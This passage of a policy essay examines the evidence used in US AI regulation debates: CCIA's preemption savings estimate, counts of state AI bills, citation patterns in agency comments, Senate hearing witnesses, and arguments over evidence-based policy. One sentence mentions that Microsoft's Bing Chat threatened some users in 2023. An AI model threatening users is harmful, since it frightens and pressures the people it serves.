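The savings estimate holds only if preemption leads another 20 of every 100 workers to use AI and contractors pass the whole gain on to the government. If half of all workers already used AI, a 20% increase in users would add only 10 of every 100, and the saving would be $19.5 billion.

The other $561 billion is extra tax revenue. Wagener starts with a forecast by Penn Wharton, a budget research group at the University of Pennsylvania, that AI will raise US output by 1.5% by 2035. That is about $659 billion that year. The federal government collects 17.3% of output in revenue, so it would gain $114 billion. Adding the smaller gains from earlier years gives $561 billion.

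Wagener then credits the entire gain from AI to preemption. His table compares the official forecast of output with the same forecast plus that gain, and labels the higher figure "With Federal Preemption". The calculation therefore assumes that AI would add nothing to output by 2035 if states kept their laws. His text makes a weaker claim, that state laws would push "most" of the benefits past the ten-year window. Penn Wharton published its forecast in September 2025, two months after the Senate rejected the moratorium, and the sentence CCIA quotes from it does not mention preemption.

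The total depends mostly on how much of AI's economic gain would really require preemption.

| Share of the gain that requires preemption | Extra tax revenue | Total, with cheaper contracts |
|---|---|---|
| 100%, as CCIA assumes | $561 billion | $600 billion |
| 50% | $281 billion | $320 billion |
| 25% | $140 billion | $179 billion |
| 10% | $56 billion | $95 billion |

CCIA gives reasons why state laws might slow adoption, such as delayed products and higher insurance premiums, but doesn't measure how much they do so. It calls its estimate conservative because it used Penn Wharton's forecast, the lowest of the four it considered. Using that forecast is cautious about AI, but CCIA's assumption about preemption is the most generous possible. The analysis also leaves out any harm that the state laws would prevent.

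Six months earlier, Wagener's *A Federal Fiscal Case for Pre-Empting Discriminatory State AI Rules* (CCIA, 2025) put the benefit much lower, at "up to" $269 billion, of which $204 billion was tax revenue. The total was lower even though the paper used a more optimistic forecast, in which AI adds 0.4 percentage points to growth every year. Penn Wharton's forecast works out at about 0.15 points a year.

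The revenue estimate rose because the method changed. In May, Wagener counted an extra $120 billion of output in each of ten years. But if growth is higher every year, the gains accumulate, reaching roughly $240 billion in the second year and totaling $6.6 trillion over the decade. At his tax rate of 17%, the revenue would have been $1.1 trillion. The May estimate was therefore too low under its own assumptions, and the November method was better in this respect. Still, an estimate that can change by hundreds of billions of dollars with the method is a poor basis for a budget.

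Wagener suggested that the savings could pay for a $2,500 cheque to every adult citizen. If Congress sent the cheques and only half of the growth depended on preemption, the policy would add nearly $280 billion to the debt. Supporters of the FRONTIER Act could not fairly cite his figure either, because the bill would leave most state AI laws in place. In November 2026 Broadband Breakfast reported that the estimate rests on CCIA's own assumptions, though this was already clear a year earlier.

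### How many state bills bind model developers

The same analysis supplied the count of 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025, of which 131 became law. CCIA took these numbers from a National Conference of State Legislatures list last updated on 10 July. The three state safety laws for frontier developers all came later, so none are among the 131.

In *Mapping AI Policy*, Curl and Rozenshtein (2026) give a higher, more complete count of over 1,200 bills for the year, almost 150 of them enacted. They complain that the media call all of these "AI legislation", although the subjects range from deepfakes to biased decisions and rogue AI systems. A deepfake law may bind only the people who make or share the images.

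CCIA's table sorts the bills by state but does not record who would have to comply. Finding out how many bind model developers would require reading the texts. At half an hour for each of the 131 laws, one researcher could finish in less than two weeks.

The number of bills introduced is an even worse guide to the burden on companies. Massachusetts legislators introduced 54 bills and enacted none, and New Jersey's introduced 78 and enacted three. CCIA predicts that each state could pass two or three AI laws a year, "each conflicting with one or more other states' laws", but the analysis does not identify any conflicting laws. The possible conflicts that Schruers later described concern online safety, not frontier models.

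### What commenters cite

Federal agencies collect evidence more formally than legislatures do. When an agency proposes a rule or asks for information, anyone can send a written comment, and most agencies publish what they receive. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, by Sarah Tran and three colleagues at the University of Washington, examines the sources that people cite in such comments on AI.

The researchers gathered 13,698 comments on 40 dockets, each covering one proposed rule or request for information. Removing comments shorter than two pages, near-identical campaign letters and unreadable files left 2,664. They used a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to match each sentence containing a citation to its source, with different instructions for hyperlinks, footnotes and reference lists.

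To test the model, the researchers marked the citations in 101 comments by hand. About 80% of the items the model extracted matched their marks, and the model found 81% to 90% of the items they had marked. It was about equally accurate on links and on footnotes or references, so citation style probably does not explain much of the difference between groups.

Comments twice as long had about 2.4 times as many citations, so the researchers compared groups at equal length. They estimated that, in a comment of typical length, a business cites about four sources, a trade association nearly seven, and a university or civil society group more than nine. Universities cited research articles at about eight times the rate of businesses.

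Trade associations cited more than three times as many legal sources and more than twice as many government sources as businesses did. A company that cites few sources in its comment may be relying on its trade association to make the detailed case, so the comparison between businesses and universities probably understates the evidence that industry as a whole supplies.

Tran and colleagues say that the low citation rate conflicts with companies' calls for evidence-based policy. Their argument would be more convincing if they had matched each company's comments to its public statements, because their business category covers every kind of firm that commented, and most of those firms may never have called for evidence-based policy.

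The study also does not record whether a comment supported or opposed a rule, so companies that cited nothing count the same whether they asked for stricter rules or opposed them. Tran and colleagues mention a 2017 study by Natalie Hemmerich and others that did record positions. It examined comments on US tobacco rules and found that opponents relied more than supporters on sources with conflicts of interest or without peer review.

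When businesses cited their own research, 64% of the citations were to preprints (papers posted before peer review), compared with 49% for civil society groups and 39% for universities. But the business figure rests on only 117 citations, 75 of them to preprints. The study's range of 55% to 72% assumes that the citations are independent of one another, which they probably are not, because 38 of the 779 organisations made over half of all the self-citations in the study. One company that often cites its own preprints could shift the result. Across all research citations, the groups did not reliably differ in how often they cited preprints.

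Tran and colleagues offer this pattern only as something to study further. They also write in their discussion that businesses cite their own research most often, but in their table, universities did so in 40% of their research citations and businesses in 16%. A table for one of the statistical models also lists 26 dockets instead of 40, without explanation.

None of this shows whether the citations influenced anyone. Tran and colleagues describe a study by Alexander Love of 854 federal rules, which found that about two thirds of agencies' references to comments came with no change to the binding text.

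### Who testifies

Far fewer people speak to legislators in person. In *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, Leach (2026) examined six AI hearings that a Senate Judiciary subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024. Leach writes that participants "overwhelmingly" represented the technology industry, and puts the number at ten of sixteen.

However, the study's appendix lists only eight of its 21 witnesses under the technology industry alone. Another three are listed under both industry and research, for a total of eleven, just over half. Two others used to work in the industry. Technology companies were well represented, but "overwhelmingly" is too strong.

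A witness's employer does not reliably indicate their position. Leach classes Yoshua Bengio as partly from industry, but Bengio later supported SB 1047, a California AI safety bill.

Leach is more persuasive on how senators used what they heard. Sam Altman of OpenAI said at one hearing that AI might one day help cure cancer, but that current systems could not. At the next hearing Senator Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the subcommittee, listed curing cancer among AI's "enormously productive uses". Leach gives several such examples but does not count them, so it is unclear how typical they were.

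Advocates of regulation also gave senators numbers that nobody could check. Stuart Russell, who later supported SB 1047, estimated that AI as generally capable as people would be worth at least $14 quadrillion. According to Leach, that is 222 times the value of the US stock market in July 2025, and Russell did not tell the hearing how he arrived at his estimate.

### Whether to wait for evidence

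Representative Lofgren and Governor Newsom both appealed to science when they opposed SB 1047. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) warn in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* that such appeals can become a way to delay regulation, and compare them with the tobacco and fossil fuel industries' calls for more research.

Much of their argument concerns where the evidence comes from. Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some users in 2023, but the company never published a report explaining why. Lawyers sometimes advise companies not to put dangers in writing, because plaintiffs can use internal documents in court. Companies may therefore have no reason to produce the evidence that a legislature is waiting for.

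Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do, from process regulation, which governs how they work. Process regulation includes duties to register models, document tests and report incidents. The researchers accept that weak evidence can justify postponing substantive regulation, but argue that it is a reason to adopt process regulation, because those rules would produce the missing information.

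SB 1047 contained both process and substantive rules. It required safety plans and audits, which are process rules, and banned the release of unreasonably risky models, which is a substantive rule. Lofgren's complaint about immature science was therefore a much stronger objection to the ban than to the audits. SB 53 consists almost entirely of process rules.

In *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (2024), Rishi Bommasani, Fei-Fei Li and fifteen other researchers argued for basing AI policy on evidence. Their demand was narrower than many demands from politicians and investors. They wanted a high standard of evidence for risks used to justify "highly committal" policies, meaning those that are hard to reverse or damaging if wrong. They also asked researchers to measure marginal risk, the danger AI adds beyond that of existing tools such as search engines.

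This caution is reasonable because a mistaken rule also imposes costs, and legislators may be slow to repair it. Bommasani's group also proposed a blueprint for matching policy responses to different conditions. If legislators agreed in advance how to respond if a test showed a certain danger, they could act faster, and opponents would find it harder to raise the standard of proof afterwards.

Casper and colleagues reply that the group's goals are too vague to tell when researchers have met them. For instance, one goal is a catalogue of risks, but a detailed one already existed. The criticism is fair, since a legislator who wanted to delay could always say the research was incomplete.

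They also object that five of the seventeen authors did not disclose ties to companies that regulation might affect. The five included Li, Ion Stoica and Joelle Pineau, a vice president at Meta. In October 2024 the group added a note that several authors had unlisted affiliations. It should have named those authors, but it did not.

The comparison with tobacco is weaker than it looks, because Casper and colleagues chose cases where the danger turned out to be real. To show that calls for evidence are usually a delaying tactic, they would also have to count cases where people waited and the danger never appeared. They also print Lofgren's letter beside testimony about tobacco from 1965 and ask readers to guess which is which. The wording is similar, but that does not show that the motives behind the two texts were similar.

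The two groups have fairly similar views on process rules. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) cites both in support of "evidence-seeking policy". Bommasani and Li also helped write the 2025 report for Newsom, which favoured several such rules.

Martin Casado, a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, argued in 2024 that governments should depart from existing rules only "once we understand the marginal risks of AI". If legislators applied that test to every new rule, they would delay regulation, whether or not Casado intended this, and block the disclosure duties that could help outsiders measure those risks.

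People also disagree about who should judge the evidence. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025), a position paper by Bommasani, proposes that NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, take on that role. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta were among the 20 organisations with the most papers at NeurIPS in 2023, according to Casper and colleagues, so any panel the conference set up would need strict disclosure rules.

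Companies can also use safety research to argue against regulation. In *Anti-Regulatory AI*, Yew and Judge (2025) examine how companies do this with technical measures such as encryption, synthetic data and federated learning, which trains a model on data that stays on users' devices. Companies present these measures as answers to worries about privacy, fairness or safety, while Yew and Judge treat them as means of legal influence too. Tran and colleagues summarise the paper as arguing that technical claims about safety can steer oversight towards voluntary standards that favour AI companies.

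A safety technique can work well and still be used as a lobbying argument. Legislators can usefully ask whether a company offers it as a way to meet a legal duty or as a reason not to have one. Under the EU's code of practice, testing is a way to meet a legal duty. The White House Accord provides for outside auditors without any legal duty behind them.

### When outsiders can check a claim

Checking claims deters false ones only if the checks can expose them in time. For the common claims in disputes over AI safety rules, that depends on where the evidence is.

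| Claim | What would test it | When outsiders can check it |
|---|---|---|
| The bill covers small start-ups | The bill's text | Before the vote |
| Two state laws conflict | Both texts | Before the vote |
| An estimate follows from its assumptions | The published method | Before the vote |
| Developers will leave or withhold their models | Where they hire and what they offer | Only afterwards |
| State laws slow the adoption of AI | Adoption in states with different laws | Only afterwards |
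| Compliance costs $5 million a year | Payroll and contracts | When the company shares them |
| A model cannot help much with a biological weapon | The full results of the developer's tests | When the company shares them |

Supporters and opponents of a law who forecast its effects can at least say what would prove them wrong. A company that expects a law to drive research out of New York could say how many research jobs it expects the state to lose, and by when. Nobody could test this forecast before the vote, but legislators could remember it when the company made another.

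Some forecasts about a law are hard to test even after it takes effect. A researcher can check whether laws on hiring software slow its adoption by comparing states that have such laws with states that don't. This is harder for laws on frontier AI models, because California's law may also change the model that people use in Texas, which would leave no unaffected state for comparison.

Companies already have internal test results and compliance cost figures before the vote, so a legislature could let an independent auditor examine them in confidence and publish a summary. Companies with a good case have some reason to cooperate. Tran and colleagues cite a survey of 115 former officials of the US Environmental Protection Agency, who valued comments with data and technical recommendations.

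The largest developers now know roughly what a year of complying with SB 53 costs them, so legislators no longer have to rely only on forecasts. A committee considering a stricter law could ask for that figure first.
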